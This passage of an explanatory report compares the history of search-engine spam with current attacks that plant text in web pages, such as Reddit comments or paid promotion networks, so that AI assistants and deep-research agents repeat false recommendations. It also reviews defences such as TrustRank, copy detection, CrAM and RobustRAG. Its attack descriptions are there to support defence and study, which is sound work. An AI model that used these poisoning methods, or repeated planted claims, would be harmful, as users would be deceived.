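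The published cases aren't a fair sample of attempts, because reporters have little reason to write about failing to fool a chatbot, and scammers who succeed have good reason to keep quiet. Liu and colleagues do report their failures, but for ethical reasons they tested only harmless subjects and excluded health, finance and politics. Developers may have put more work into protecting answers on those subjects, and attackers have more to gain from changing them.

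An operator could learn much more from its own records. When someone reports a manipulated answer, the operator could rerun the question on saved versions of the model from before and after training with the grounding reward. It could give each version the exact pages its system retrieved for the original answer and compare how often each repeats the false claim.

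## What search engines learned from fighting spam

Publishers were manipulating search results long before AI systems began using them to answer questions. Adversarial information retrieval is the study of search when some publishers write pages to deceive the ranking system. Repeatedly, search engines have ranked pages by some sign of quality, publishers have learned to produce that sign without the quality, and the engines have had to find one that is harder to fake. A grounding reward also relies on a sign of quality, which is support from a page.

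### Repeated words, hidden text and cloaking

*Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) classifies the spamming techniques of the time, based on work with experts at a major search engine. It defines spam as any deliberate action that gives a page a better ranking than its true value justifies. This definition includes much of what search optimizers sold as "ethical".

The oldest tricks exploited how search engines match words. A basic formula, TFIDF, multiplies how often a word appears on a page by how rare it is across the collection. If "apple" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words, and 4 of the collection's 40 pages contain it, the page scores 6/30 × 40/4 = 2. A publisher who adds "apple" twelve more times raises the score to 18/42 × 10, or about 4.3, without telling the reader anything new. Spammers also stuffed words into titles, web addresses and the keyword tags in a page's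 code. They abused the tags so heavily that search engines gave them little weight or ignored them, which made the tags useless to honest publishers too.

Some spammers hid all this from visitors by writing white text on a white background. Others used cloaking, in which a web server recognizes a search engine's crawler by its network address or software name and sends it a different page from the one people see.

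Most of these tricks have a present counterpart:

| Trick in 2005 | What it exploited | Present counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating search terms | Scores for matching words | Titles worded like a user's question |
| Stitching copied text together | Scores for matching many queries | Pages mass-produced with language models |
| Link farms | Scores for incoming links | Networks of accounts that repeat one recommendation |
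| Links in blog comments and guest books | The standing of the host site | Claims added to Reddit threads and other editable pages |
| Buying expired web addresses | Old links to the address | Reviving old accounts |
| Hidden text and cloaking | The difference between what crawlers and people see | Hidden instructions to AI systems |

Spammers also built "honey pots", pages that offered something useful, such as copies of Unix manuals, so that people would link to them. Hidden links on these pages then passed the benefit to spam pages. The Medium article in Ahrefs' experiment earned trust in a similar way, by debunking obvious lies before adding new ones.

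Older spam tricks mostly changed a page's rank, and anyone who clicked could see that the page was useless, but newer ones can also change what the answer says.

### PageRank and link farms

Links looked harder to fake than words because other people have to make them. PageRank treats a link as a vote and gives more weight to votes from important pages:

$$r(p)=\alpha\sum_{q\to p}\frac{r(q)}{\omega(q)}+(1-\alpha)\frac{1}{N}$$

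Here $r(p)$ is the score of page $p$, and the sum covers every page $q$ that links to it. Each page $q$ divides its score equally among the $\omega(q)$ pages it links to. $N$ is the number of pages on the web, and the constant $\alpha$ is usually 0.85. The last term gives every page the same small score, regardless of which pages link to it.

A spammer can collect these free scores by creating $n$ pages that all link to one target page, which links back to each of them. Without any links from outside, the formula gives the target a score of

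$$\frac{1+\alpha n}{(1+\alpha)N}$$

With 1,000 such pages, that is about $460/N$, while the average page on the web scores at most $1/N$. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina call this structure a spam farm. They wrote that spam farms had been prohibitively expensive a few years earlier but had become very common as domain names and hosting became cheaper. This made PageRank easier to manipulate, even though its formula had not changed.

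### TrustRank

Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, replaced the free score with one that depends on human judgement. Their method relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones, because their authors have little reason to. It has four steps:

1. Find pages from which links lead to many others. The researchers did this by running PageRank with every link reversed.
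2. Have a person judge the top pages on this list as good or bad.
3. Divide a starting score of 1 equally among the good ones, which are the seeds, and give every other page 0.
4. Spread the score along links by applying this formula repeatedly, 20 times in their experiments:

$$t(p)=\alpha\sum_{q\to p}\frac{t(q)}{\omega(q)}+(1-\alpha)\,d(p)$$

Here $t(p)$ is the page's trust and $d(p)$ is its starting score. The formula is the same as PageRank's except that $d(p)$ replaces $1/N$. Trust weakens with distance from the seeds because each step multiplies it by the damping factor, 0.85. Each link also passes on less trust when its page has many links, on the theory that people choose links less carefully when they add hundreds of them.

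Consider a web of four pages. A university page and a health site link to each other, and so do a spam page and a second page that the spammer made to promote it. PageRank can't tell the two pairs apart and gives every page 0.25. If the university is the only seed, the trust scores of the first pair must satisfy

$$t_{\text{univ}} = 0.85\,t_{\text{health}} + 0.15, \qquad t_{\text{health}} = 0.85\,t_{\text{univ}}$$

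The solution is 0.54 for the university and 0.46 for the health site. The spam pages get 0 because no trusted page links to them, and a thousand more farm pages wouldn't change that.

If the spammer posts a comment on the health site with a link to the spam page, half of the trust that the health site passes on goes to the spammer.

| Page | PageRank before the comment | TrustRank before | TrustRank after |
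|---|---|---|---|
| University (seed) | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Health site | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Spam page | 0.25 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Spammer's second page | 0.25 | 0 | 0.26 |

The spam page ranks above the seed because the spammer's two pages pass trust only to each other. Such a small web exaggerates the effect, since a health site with a hundred links would give the comment only 1% of the trust it passes on. But the researchers' seven-page example has the same weakness: a single link from a good page gave a bad page more trust than two of the four good pages had.

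For the main experiment, Gyöngyi and colleagues grouped the pages in the AltaVista search engine's August 2003 index into about 31 million sites. Their first list of candidate seeds was full of spam because spammers had copied entire web directories, including all their outgoing links. The researchers dropped candidates that no major directory listed, judged the top 1,250 of the rest by hand and kept 178. They accepted only sites run by an identifiable body such as a government agency, university or company.

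To test the result, they sorted all sites by PageRank and divided them into 20 groups with equal total scores, so the first group had 86 sites and the last had 5 million. They sampled 50 sites from each group and could classify 748 of the 1,000 as good or spam. Spam made up 18% of these overall, almost 20% in the second-highest PageRank group, and about half in the ninth and tenth. When they ranked the sites by TrustRank instead, the top five groups had virtually no spam, and spam sites from the second PageRank group fell an average of seven groups.

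The method helped much less further down the ranking. The top ten TrustRank groups contained 55% of the sample's good sites, and 86% of the sites in those groups were good, compared with 82% of the whole sample. More than 13 million sites got no trust, whether or not they were honest, because no other site linked to them. This mattered little to AltaVista's users because such sites ranked low anyway. But when someone asks about an obscure company, the only honest page may be one that nobody links to.

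### Judging the text itself

Search engines can also look for spam in a page's text. Content-based detectors take statistics about a page, such as how often it repeats words or how closely it resembles other pages, and compare them with those of known spam. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina suggested using such methods to find farms whose pages a program had generated. Other detectors use links or users' behaviour, such as which results they click.

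Spammers also adapted to text filters that caught plain repetition, by scattering their search terms through copied news articles. *Topical TrustRank* (2006), a follow-up to TrustRank, noted that no method could detect every kind of spam at once.

Search engines combine several methods and keep updating them. Google periodically improves SpamBrain, its AI-based spam detection system, to catch new types of spam. A penalized site that fixes its violations may recover only after the automated systems have monitored it for months, so the penalty can last long after a business deletes the offending pages.

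### When every publisher responds to the ranking

Game theory helps explain why honest publishers join in. Suppose two equally good clinics compete for 100 visits to their websites. If neither rewrites its page to rank higher, or if both do, they get 50 visits each. If only one does, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Rewriting gains a clinic 30 visits whatever the other does, since it gets 80 instead of 50 or 50 instead of 20. Both will therefore rewrite if it costs less than 30 visits are worth. They will still get 50 visits each, but both will have paid for the rewriting.

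This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that neither clinic can do better by changing only its own choice. Researchers have studied which ranking rules lead to an equilibrium and how publishers change their pages along the way. In the example, a search engine could prevent the waste by using a sign of quality that takes more effort to fake than 30 visits are worth, or by reducing the reward for ranking first.

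In *RLRF*, Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) trained language models to play this game. All the players start with the same short text, and in each round they revise it after seeing only how the last versions ranked. To create training data, the researchers had a model write several versions of a text and recorded which ranked highest and lowest. They then used DPO, the preference method behind Context-DPO, to make the model favour the kind of text that ranked highest. In another version, copies of a model competed over several rounds, so the training data also reflected how rivals respond.

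The trained models consistently beat models that were only prompted, including under ranking functions they hadn't trained on. A publisher can therefore train a model to win rankings without knowing the formula. The competitions were simulations with texts of about 150 words, and a live search engine would be harder to learn from. None of the four ranking functions in the study checked whether a text was true, so the models weren't rewarded for keeping their texts accurate.

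### Writing pages for AI systems to cite

According to *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Aggarwal and colleagues formalized generative engine optimization (GEO), the practice of getting pages into AI answers, as an optimization problem. They showed that authoritative language, citations, quotations and statistics can affect whether a source appears in an AI system's answer.

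These features were a reasonable sign of quality when someone had to do research to produce them. Now a language model can make up a statistic and an expert to quote in seconds. The planted articles in Liu and colleagues' test contained such details.

Later work shows that a spammer may not need a whole article. The paper on deep-research agents tested three open systems that search many times and write a report. In one example, the researchers added a sentence to the search result for a Reddit thread about food in Austin, recommending an invented restaurant called Sol Azteca. The system's report then called the restaurant "highly recommended". When the search had returned one altered result, 38% to 51% of reports across topics mentioned what the attacker was promoting, and as few as 13 words were enough. The researchers changed the results on their way to the agent, not on the real web,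 so the test did not account for moderators who might delete such a comment.

This attack resembles comment spam, except that the comment can work on its own, without a link. In 2005, a spam comment had to send readers or PageRank to the spammer's own site.

*GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mapped an operation in China that is the closest present counterpart to a link farm. The researchers paid a GEO company to publish two articles about a fictitious firm, looked up which other brands the same accounts had promoted, and searched for those brands to find more accounts. This led them to 1,985 accounts on three platforms, with 466,357 articles that they classified as paid promotion. The accounts pose as news outlets or experts, but on the video platform Bilibili the typical account has nine followers. The articles depend on search engines and AI assistants to find them.

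Between June 2024 and September 2026, 188 accounts published 1,185 articles naming one client, a bicycle brand. Many of the articles ranked bicycle makers as "one king and four queens". When the researchers asked Baidu's assistant Wenxin to rank road-bike brands, it repeated this ranking in two of three runs, with the client as king.

The researchers also asked nine assistants nine questions about product categories and traced the 1,580 different pages the assistants cited. Network accounts had written 4.5% of these pages. Counting probable copies on other sites raises the share to 7.2%, and counting every page that names the client in question, including genuine coverage, raises it to 20%.

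The articles' effect on the answers is harder to determine. In a second set of questions, answers named the network's clients 52% of the time and the leading brand in each category 68% of the time. The clients' rate is high for lesser-known brands, but clients with more articles weren't named more often, and some had independent coverage.

The network also changed its style after a Chinese television programme exposed this kind of marketing in March 2026, with ranked lists as its example. On the core Bilibili accounts, the share of paid articles with a ranking in the title fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles with a buyer's question became more common. In September, the bicycle campaign switched within days to publishing mostly "corrections" that called the rankings misleading and then gave the brand's "real" standing.

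The timing doesn't prove that the network was avoiding detection, since its clients may have asked for something else. But a filter trained to recognize ranked lists would have missed the corrections either way. Tang and colleagues conclude that platforms need to check how accounts behave as well as what they post. Two patterns are better warning signs than anything in the articles: several accounts promoting the same obscure brand within a day of each other, and a pair of accounts on different platforms posting the same headline, typically about half an hour apart.

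### Google's spam rules for AI answers

Google clarified on May 15, 2026 that its spam policies cover AI answers, according to its *Latest documentation updates*. Its definition of spam now includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". The policies cover old tricks such as keyword stuffing, hidden text, link spam and the abuse of expired domains. They also forbid mass-produced pages with little value, whether or not AI wrote them, and fake contact details for real businesses, which the customer-service scams relied on. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results.

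Penalties designed for search can protect AI answers because the answers depend on the same index. Google says in a guide for website owners that its AI features use the main ranking systems to find pages. If Google removes a page from the index, these features can't retrieve it. In the earlier formula for an attack's success, $r \times f$, a penalty reduces $r$, the chance that the page reaches the model, but doesn't change $f$.

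The same guide tells website owners to ignore much of the advice GEO companies sell, such as cutting text into small pieces for AI systems. It says seeking inauthentic mentions across the web "isn't as helpful as it might seem". It also warns that creating a page for every variation of a query counts as spam if the main purpose is to manipulate rankings or AI answers. These variations include the extra queries that Google's system generates from a user's question.

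Google has an interest in saying that manipulation doesn't work, but Tang and colleagues' results give some independent evidence for the claim. In October 2026, five months after the clarification, 3% of the pages that Google's AI Overviews cited and 5% of those that its AI Mode cited came from the Chinese network or were probable copies of its articles, compared with 22% for Wenxin. Google's spam rules may not explain the difference, because Wenxin takes many of its sources from Baidu's own publishing platform, where the network has many accounts.

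Google's policy on borrowed reputation addresses a problem that TrustRank left open. Google generally assumes that a new page is as good as the rest of its site, so a casino can benefit from placing an advertisement on a respected medical site. Google may penalize such pages, but in the European Economic Area, since August 2026, it may instead rank that part of the site on its own merits, separately from the rest. Forums and comment sections are exempt from this policy, although spam posted on them breaks another rule.

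### From ranked lists to single answers

TrustRank's use of seeds should carry over well to AI systems. The researchers used 178 carefully chosen seed sites to clear almost all spam from the top of a ranking of 31 million sites, and a company that runs an assistant could vet far more seeds. But judging whole sites works only if someone is responsible for everything on them. Gyöngyi and colleagues left 22 sites out of their test because each hosted personal pages by too many people to be judged good or bad as a whole. Liu and colleagues' survey showed that AI systems now rely heavily on sites like these.

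Excluding such sites also removes useful information, because people often share first-hand experience on forums and nowhere else. When the researchers studying deep-research agents removed all user-written pages from the results, they blocked the attack, but the reports got worse. An operator would do better to judge individual accounts than whole platforms.

Making spam harder to produce still works too, but the text of a page is no longer a good place to do it. In the example of the two clinics, each rewrites its page when the gain outweighs the effort, and language models have removed almost all of that effort. A long history of honest posts takes more time to fake, but Tang and colleagues found 250 Bilibili accounts with old registrations that had first posted in 2024 or later, and 69 that had resumed posting after at least a year of silence. Someone may have bought these accounts for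 their age, much as spammers in 2005 bought expired domains for their old links.

Penalties only deter publishers with something to lose, and an account with nine followers has very little. More than half of the network's accounts that started in 2025 had published no paid articles in the last 60 days of the study, but the network kept adding new accounts, and the number active each month didn't fall after the television programme.

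The client has more to lose than the account, and the network can't hide the client because every article has to name it. A search engine or assistant could stop recommending brands that pay for such campaigns. But a company could then buy spam in a competitor's name to get it penalized, so the operator would need good evidence of who had paid.

Search and AI answers differ most in what the user sees. A search page lists ten results side by side, so a user can skip an unfamiliar site in eighth place. An assistant combines the pages it reads into one answer, so a spammer who once had to reach the first few places may now only need to be among those pages.

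A single answer could also be safer than a list, because a model can compare ten pages more thoroughly than most people would. If trained to do so, it could detect that nine of them trace back to one company's press release and report this to the user.

Support from a page has the same weakness as the signs of quality that search engines used to rely on. It becomes less useful as more people write pages to influence models. A search engine can respond by changing its ranking formula. A developer who has trained a model to follow the pages it is given can filter those pages or change the prompt, but the habit stays in the model's weights until someone retrains the model.

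## Weighing sources by origin and counting copies once

An operator who can't retrain a model can still change how much each page counts towards the model's answers. Under provenance-weighted trust, a claim's weight depends on who originated it and how reliable that origin has been. Ten pages that repeat one press release then count as one origin, and a claim from an unreliable origin counts for little however many pages repeat it.

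### How much one source is worth

Take a yes-or-no question and a source that gives the right answer with probability $r$, whichever answer that is. If the source gives yes, the odds of yes rise by a factor of

$$\frac{r}{1-r}$$

because the source would give yes with probability $r$ if yes were right and $1-r$ if it were wrong. A source of reliability 0.95 has a factor of 0.95/0.05 = 19, and one of reliability 0.7 has a factor of about 2.33. At 0.5 the factor is 1, so the source is no better than a coin toss and leaves the odds where they were. If several sources are independent, so that an error by one makes an error by another no more likely, their factors multiply.

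Now start from even odds. One primary source of reliability 0.95 gives yes, and eight copies of a page of reliability 0.7 give no.

| How the system counts the copies | Factor for yes | Factor for no | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight independent sources | 19 | 2.33⁸ ≈ 879 | No wins by about 46 to 1 |
| One origin | 19 | 2.33 | Yes wins by about 8 to 1 |

The same nine pages lead the system to either 98% confidence in no or 89% confidence in yes, depending on how it counts the copies. A publisher could outweigh the primary source with fewer than eight copies, since four already give a factor of about 30.

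The formula assumes that a source errs equally often in both directions, but interested parties err more often in their own favor. A clinic's website will call the clinic the best in town whether or not it is. The general factor is the probability that the source would make the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that it would make the claim if it were false. For the clinic's boast, both probabilities are close to 1, so the factor is also close to 1, even if the site is accurate about its opening hours.

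### Models treat copies as confirmation

Honest publishers often copy each other. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 had a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the copies came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner, or syndication.

They then tested whether language models count such copies as extra evidence. Four models judged 80 false claims about invented people, which the models could not check from memory. Without a report, the models accepted at most 1% of the claims. The table shows how many they accepted after reading one report, three identical copies from different outlets, the same copies with a note that all were reprints of one wire story, or three differently worded reports.

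| Model | 1 report | 3 copies | 3 copies with the note | 3 different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The two small models treated copies as confirmation, and the note made no significant difference. Part of the effect came from the outlets' names. When all three copies carried the same outlet's name, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. An attacker can add outlet names by buying a few domains.

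With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim, including all the true claims about invented people. It should have counted three reprints of one story as one report, and it accepted single reports 64% of the time. It seems to have treated the note as a warning rather than as information about the number of sources. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepts 93% of single reports, so removing the copies helps it little.

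Copies also use up an agent's time. In *GraphEcho*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave agents six steps each to explore a network of evidence about a fictional claim. Across four models, adding routes to the same supporting observation raised the share of steps spent on already-seen evidence by 6 to 39 percentage points. When the researchers grouped the routes by origin in a separate test of judgement, the extra routes had almost no effect, but additional sources still had one.

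### Text alone doesn't show where a report came from

To count copies once, a system has to know which reports are copies. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, shows that it can't always tell from the reports themselves. (A Sybil attack is the creation of many fake identities by one participant. An epistemic Sybil is a report that adds no information to those already counted.)

The proof takes two reports, each right 70% of the time, that both give yes. If the second is a copy of the first, the probability of yes is 70%. If the two are independent, it is

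$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2+0.3^2}\approx 84.5\%$$

The texts are identical in both cases, so a rule that uses only the texts and their reliability must give the same answer for both. That answer will be wrong by at least 7 percentage points in one of them. To do better, the system needs outside information such as agency credits, ownership records, links or publication times.

Treating all reports with a common source as exactly one report can also be a mistake. Two journalists who read the same 200-page court ruling may each notice something the other missed. For estimates of a quantity with normally distributed errors, Bara gives the number of independent reports that $m$ related ones are worth:

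$$m_{\text{eff}}=\frac{m}{1+\rho(m-1)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the reports' errors. Eight reports are worth eight independent ones if $\rho$ is 0, about 1.8 if it is 0.5, and one if it is 1. At 0.5, the total would stay below 2 however many reports were added.

Bara measured this with a small language model that read invented memos and estimated a company's revenue. Each estimate came with a range that should have contained the true figure 95% of the time. The range from a single reading did so 94.0% of the time, but the range from 32 readings of the same memo, treated as independent, did so only 26.3% of the time, because it had narrowed far more than the estimate had improved. The results imply a correlation of about 0.81 between readings of the same memo, so 32 readings were worth about 1.2 independent ones. Treating 16 readings as independent did no harm when they came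 from 16 separate memos. A company that has a dozen agents read the same page and vote should therefore not count their agreement as a dozen confirmations.

### Reworded copies

The usual way to find copies is to look for shared runs of words. Metales and colleagues' detector did this and linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals. It linked none of the 200 articles that phi4 had paraphrased, and it also missed rewrites by two other models.

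Comparing meaning instead of wording does not reliably solve the problem. In another experiment, Bara attached differently worded explanations to reports while leaving the estimates unchanged, then grouped the reports by the similarity of their explanations. The average number of groups changed by 1.4 when the wording changed, but by only 0.04 when the true number of sources rose from one to four. At the chosen threshold, the method merged 62% of pairs from different sources when their explanations were worded alike, and separated 85% of pairs from the same source when their explanations were worded differently. No threshold kept both errors low. The explanations were artificial and designed to mislead, but an attacker would also design explanations to mislead.

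Metales and colleagues had more success with names, dates, numbers and quotations. A program that rewrites an article keeps most of these, whereas a reporter who covers the event independently usually adds another witness or figure. They classed the later of two similar articles as a copy if fewer than 40% of these items were new. This rule caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports. It caught 74% when phi4 had instructions to add invented details. But it caught only 17% of articles that human journalists had based on the same source, because journalists tend to add their own material.

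The researchers then inserted true and false claims into 15,084 real news articles. They compared giving phi4 all the reports of a claim with giving it only the earliest report from each group of detected copies.

| How the attacker spread a false claim | Accepted, all reports shown | Accepted, one report per group |
|---|---|---|
| Ten reprints | 57% | 9% |
| Ten rewrites | 67% | 14% |
| Ten rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% |
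| Two separately written stories | 62% | 61% |

Removing copies reduced the share of true claims that phi4 accepted by only 2.4 percentage points. The share fell by 10 points for Llama 3.2, which relied more heavily on repetition. The result in the first row looks somewhat better than it should, because the researchers had used the same detector to find those reprints.

The last row shows the most serious gap. Two publishers who agree on a lie and write their own stories have not copied each other, so there is no copy to remove. Coordinating two outlets used to take people and planning, but one person with a language model can now write both stories. The evidence that could expose the coordination is outside the articles, in who owns the sites, when the stories appeared and who paid for them.

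### Turning down attention to doubtful pages

Once a system has a credibility score for each page, it has to apply it. The crudest way is to drop every page below some score, which also discards whatever those pages got right. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CrAM*, instead reduce a page's influence inside the model. A language model has many attention heads, components that determine how strongly each piece of the input affects the processing of the rest. Their method has three steps:

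1. Find the heads that matter. On 100 sample questions, each with one false document, the researchers reduced the attention that one head paid to the false document and measured how much less likely the wrong answer became. They did this for every head and kept those with the largest effect.
2. Rescale the credibility scores of the pages for a new question, so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1.
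3. In the chosen heads, multiply the attention to each page by its rescaled score, then adjust the total back to 1.

The main test gave each model four Wikipedia passages and one false news story written by GPT-3.5. The table shows the share of correct answers on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

| Model | Without the false story | With it, no defence | Scores stated in the prompt | CrAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
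| Qwen1.5-7B | 55.3% | 25.0% | 27.4% | 52.9% |
| Llama2-13B | 62.5% | 28.0% | 23.1% | 59.9% |
| Llama3-8B | 64.3% | 36.8% | 53.5% | 64.4% |

When one story in five was false, the models gave about half as many correct answers, and CrAM restored nearly all of the lost ones. Simply stating the scores in the prompt substantially helped only Llama3-8B, so a model can have the right information about its sources and still fail to use it.

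However, the researchers got these results with perfect scores, giving every genuine passage a 10 and every false story a 1. Anyone with scores that good could delete the false story and get the results in the first column. The method is more useful when scores are uncertain, and Deng and colleagues report that it also beat deletion when GPT-3.5 assigned the scores.

The rescaling also has a drawback when every source is good. If five pages have scores from 0.90 to 0.95, the one at 0.90 still becomes a 0 and the chosen heads give it no attention. The method also changes the inside of the model, so only someone with access to the weights can use it.

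### One page, one vote

Another approach needs no credibility scores. It limits what any single page can do, whoever wrote it. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, call their system RobustRAG. In the version for short answers, it works as follows:

1. The model answers the question ten times, reading a different one of the ten retrieved pages each time. It can reply that it doesn't know.
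2. A program extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. Repeating a word within one answer doesn't raise its count.
3. The program keeps the keywords that appear in enough of the answers.
4. The model writes a final answer from those keywords, without seeing the pages.

Because the model never reads the pages together, a false page can't discredit the others or instruct the model to ignore them. It can only affect the answer based on that page.

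This makes it possible to prove a limit on the damage. The proof is simplest for multiple-choice questions, where the system just takes the most common answer. Suppose an attacker adds one page to the results on Claude Shannon's birth and pushes out the lowest-ranked honest page, leaving nine honest pages. If six of them lead to 1916 and two to 1917, the attacker can bring 1917 up to three votes, and 1916 still wins. In general, if the leading answer is ahead by more votes than the attacker has pages, the result is safe regardless of what the attacker writes or how much they know about the system.

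On 100 current-events questions from RealtimeQA, RobustRAG with Mistral-7B answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. For 38% of the questions, the researchers could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever a single malicious page contained. Known attacks did much less damage than this worst case allows. With one page of false evidence in the results, RobustRAG gave the attacker's answer 15% of the time instead of 80%, and still answered 72% correctly.

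Xiang and colleagues assume that useful honest pages outnumber malicious ones. RobustRAG's guarantee weakens with each malicious page and disappears when five of ten pages are malicious. They consider a small number of malicious pages realistic for web search, since an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results. That may be true for Shannon's birthday, but it is less likely for an obscure subject. In one of the live tests, $14 bought 13 posts on such a subject. RobustRAG gives each page a vote, so eight copies get eight votes. A system could group copies by origin first and give each group one vote, but then the guarantee would depend on how accurately it grouped them.

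The method is also weak on questions that few pages answer. To pass the third step, a keyword must appear in at least a fifth of the answers other than "I don't know", or in three of them if a fifth would be more than three. If only five pages contain an answer, a false name can pass with the support of one page. The researchers also tested only questions that a single page can answer. If one page names William Flannery's employer and another gives the year that employer entered publishing, neither page alone can answer when his employer entered publishing.

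Debate also assigns one reader to each page but lets the readers respond to each other. In MADAM-RAG, a system from 2025, each agent holds one document and answers from it. Another model summarizes the answers, and the agents can then defend or revise their own over several rounds. This helps with ambiguous questions, where two documents can both be right because they are about different people with the same name. Its developers reported gains of up to 15.8 percentage points on questions from FaithEval that required the system to suppress misinformation. But agents that hold copies of one page will all argue for the same answer, so a debate system still has to count those copies as one source.

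### Removing pages that look alike

*TrustRAG* (2025) uses the similarity between retrieved passages to detect malicious ones. It represents each passage's meaning as a list of numbers, sorts the passages into two clusters and treats an unusually dense cluster as suspicious. It then combines the remaining passages with the model's own knowledge. The method assumes that passages an attacker generates for the same question will resemble each other more than legitimate ones do. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) relies on the same assumption and removes documents that lie too close to the centre of their cluster.

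Planted texts often look alike, but so do honest reprints, which made up almost a fifth of the news articles in Metales and colleagues' sample. A filter like this could delete an accurate agency report because thirty newspapers carried it, whereas counting the reprints once would keep it. The filter would also miss a single planted page, which has no near-copies.

### What the attack success rate leaves out

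Researchers usually judge these defences by how many attacks they stop. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, point out that a defence can also make the system give the attacker's answer when it otherwise wouldn't, for instance by removing an honest passage. To count both kinds of change, they recorded four answers to every question, with and without planted passages and with the defence on and off.

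On 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one passage, they added one planted passage and looked for the attacker's answer in the output. Without a defence, it appeared in 60 outputs. With their adapted version of TrustRAG, the total was still 60, because the attacker's answer disappeared from 20 of those outputs but appeared in 20 others that had been free of it.

The researchers then read all 40 answers that had changed. Sixteen of the 20 improvements were real, but only six of the 20 new failures were. In the other 14, the model had mentioned the attacker's answer to question or reject it. A program that searches for a name can't distinguish an endorsement from a warning, so it will penalize the kind of answer a careful assistant should give. When a second language model judged whether each answer endorsed the false claim, the number of endorsements fell from 35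 without the defence to 11 with it.

The same method exposed problems with other defences. An instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised the number of endorsements from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions. Similar instructions had sharply reduced successful attacks in *DisarmRAG*'s tests, so a prompt that protects one model may harm another. A detector based on unusual gaps in the passages' search scores caught 59 of 60 successful attacks when there was one planted passage, but none of 96 when there were five, probably because the planted passages then filled most of the input and no longer stood out.

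A defence can also get a low attack rate by making answers vague. On 200 ordinary questions from HotpotQA, the judge couldn't decide whether TrustRAG's answer was right in 147 cases, compared with 80 for the undefended system. Dahal and Xiong therefore leave open how much the defence worsens answers for honest users. They tested adapted versions of TrustRAG and RobustRAG on a common set-up, and the originals may behave differently.

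### Estimating a site's reliability

Any system that weights sources needs a value for $r$. TrustRank inferred trust from links, so it missed honest sites that nobody linked to. Knowledge-based trust, which Google researchers proposed in 2015, instead infers it from the facts a site states. Software extracts each fact as a subject, relation and object. The method then alternates between two estimates: a fact is more likely to be true if reliable sites state it, and a site is more reliable if its facts are likely to be true. It estimates the extraction software's mistakes separately, so a site doesn't lose credit for a sentence the software misread. The researchers applied the method to 2.8 billion extracted facts and scored about 119 million pages.

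An attacker can build up a good record on purpose. One simple estimate of reliability, Laplace's rule, is

$$r=\frac{c+1}{n+2}$$

where $c$ of the $n$ facts checked so far were correct. A site that copies 18 facts from Wikipedia reaches 19/20, or 0.95, and its next claim gets a factor of 19 even if it is a lie about a competitor. Counting copies once helps here too, because a copied fact should earn the copier no credit. It would also make sense to keep separate records by subject. A site with accurate football results hasn't shown that it knows anything about medicine.

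Bought and hijacked sites are harder to handle because their good records are genuine. The scammers who planted false airline phone numbers used hacked government and university websites. Suppose a source has a reliability of 0.95, but there is a 5% chance that someone has hijacked the page and made it false. Its overall reliability is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and its factor falls from 19 to about 9. Even a source that otherwise made no mistakes would have a factor of only 19 with the same risk of hijacking. On questions that attract fraud, such as a bank's phone number, the risk may be much higher than 5%, so it makes sense to require confirmation from the bank's own site.

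An operator could lower a site's score when its domain changes hands or when pages on an unrelated subject suddenly appear. But Bara notes that a system that gives more weight to independent evidence also gives people a reason to hide where theirs came from. The better such a system works, the more an attacker gains by disguising a copy as an original.

### Strangers' comments on trusted sites

A reliable site can contain unreliable text. If the system applies a forum thread's reliability of 0.9 to everything on the page, a comment that a stranger added this morning gets a factor of 9. If the stranger is advertising a restaurant, the right factor is close to 1.

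*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, a paper from Cornell Tech, found that pages users can write or edit made up 17% to 23% of what three open research systems retrieved. Among commercial systems, such pages accounted for 12% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports, but only three of 748 in OpenAI Deep Research's. One of the open systems retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 different product-comparison questions.

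Surrounding a planted comment with genuine ones gave only limited protection. When the researchers added about 130 words to the end of complete Reddit threads, the planted text made up at most 4% of everything the systems retrieved. In runs where the altered thread reached the system, 30% to 53% of the reports still mentioned the product. Reports mentioned an invented roadside-assistance service far more often than an invented cryptocurrency, perhaps because the models were more likely to discount claims about the cryptocurrency.

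After the team released an early version of the paper, moderators of a Reddit community about medical supplements said that people were already trying this. The researchers then simulated an attack on 460 questions about supplements, a subject where a bad recommendation can injure someone. Most of the questions were about substances without US regulatory approval. The altered search result reached the system for 99 questions, and 46 of the reports, or 10% of the full 460, mentioned a compound that doesn't exist.

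A filter that removes text a language model rates as improbable can catch older attacks on retrieval, which often used garbled strings of words. But the planted comments were more fluent than ordinary ones, so such a filter would tend to remove real users' comments instead. Blocking all user-written sites stopped the attack and lowered the reports' automatic quality score only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, though the researchers caution that such scores barely reflect the loss of first-hand accounts. A fixed list of blocked sites would also miss smaller forums and hacked pages.

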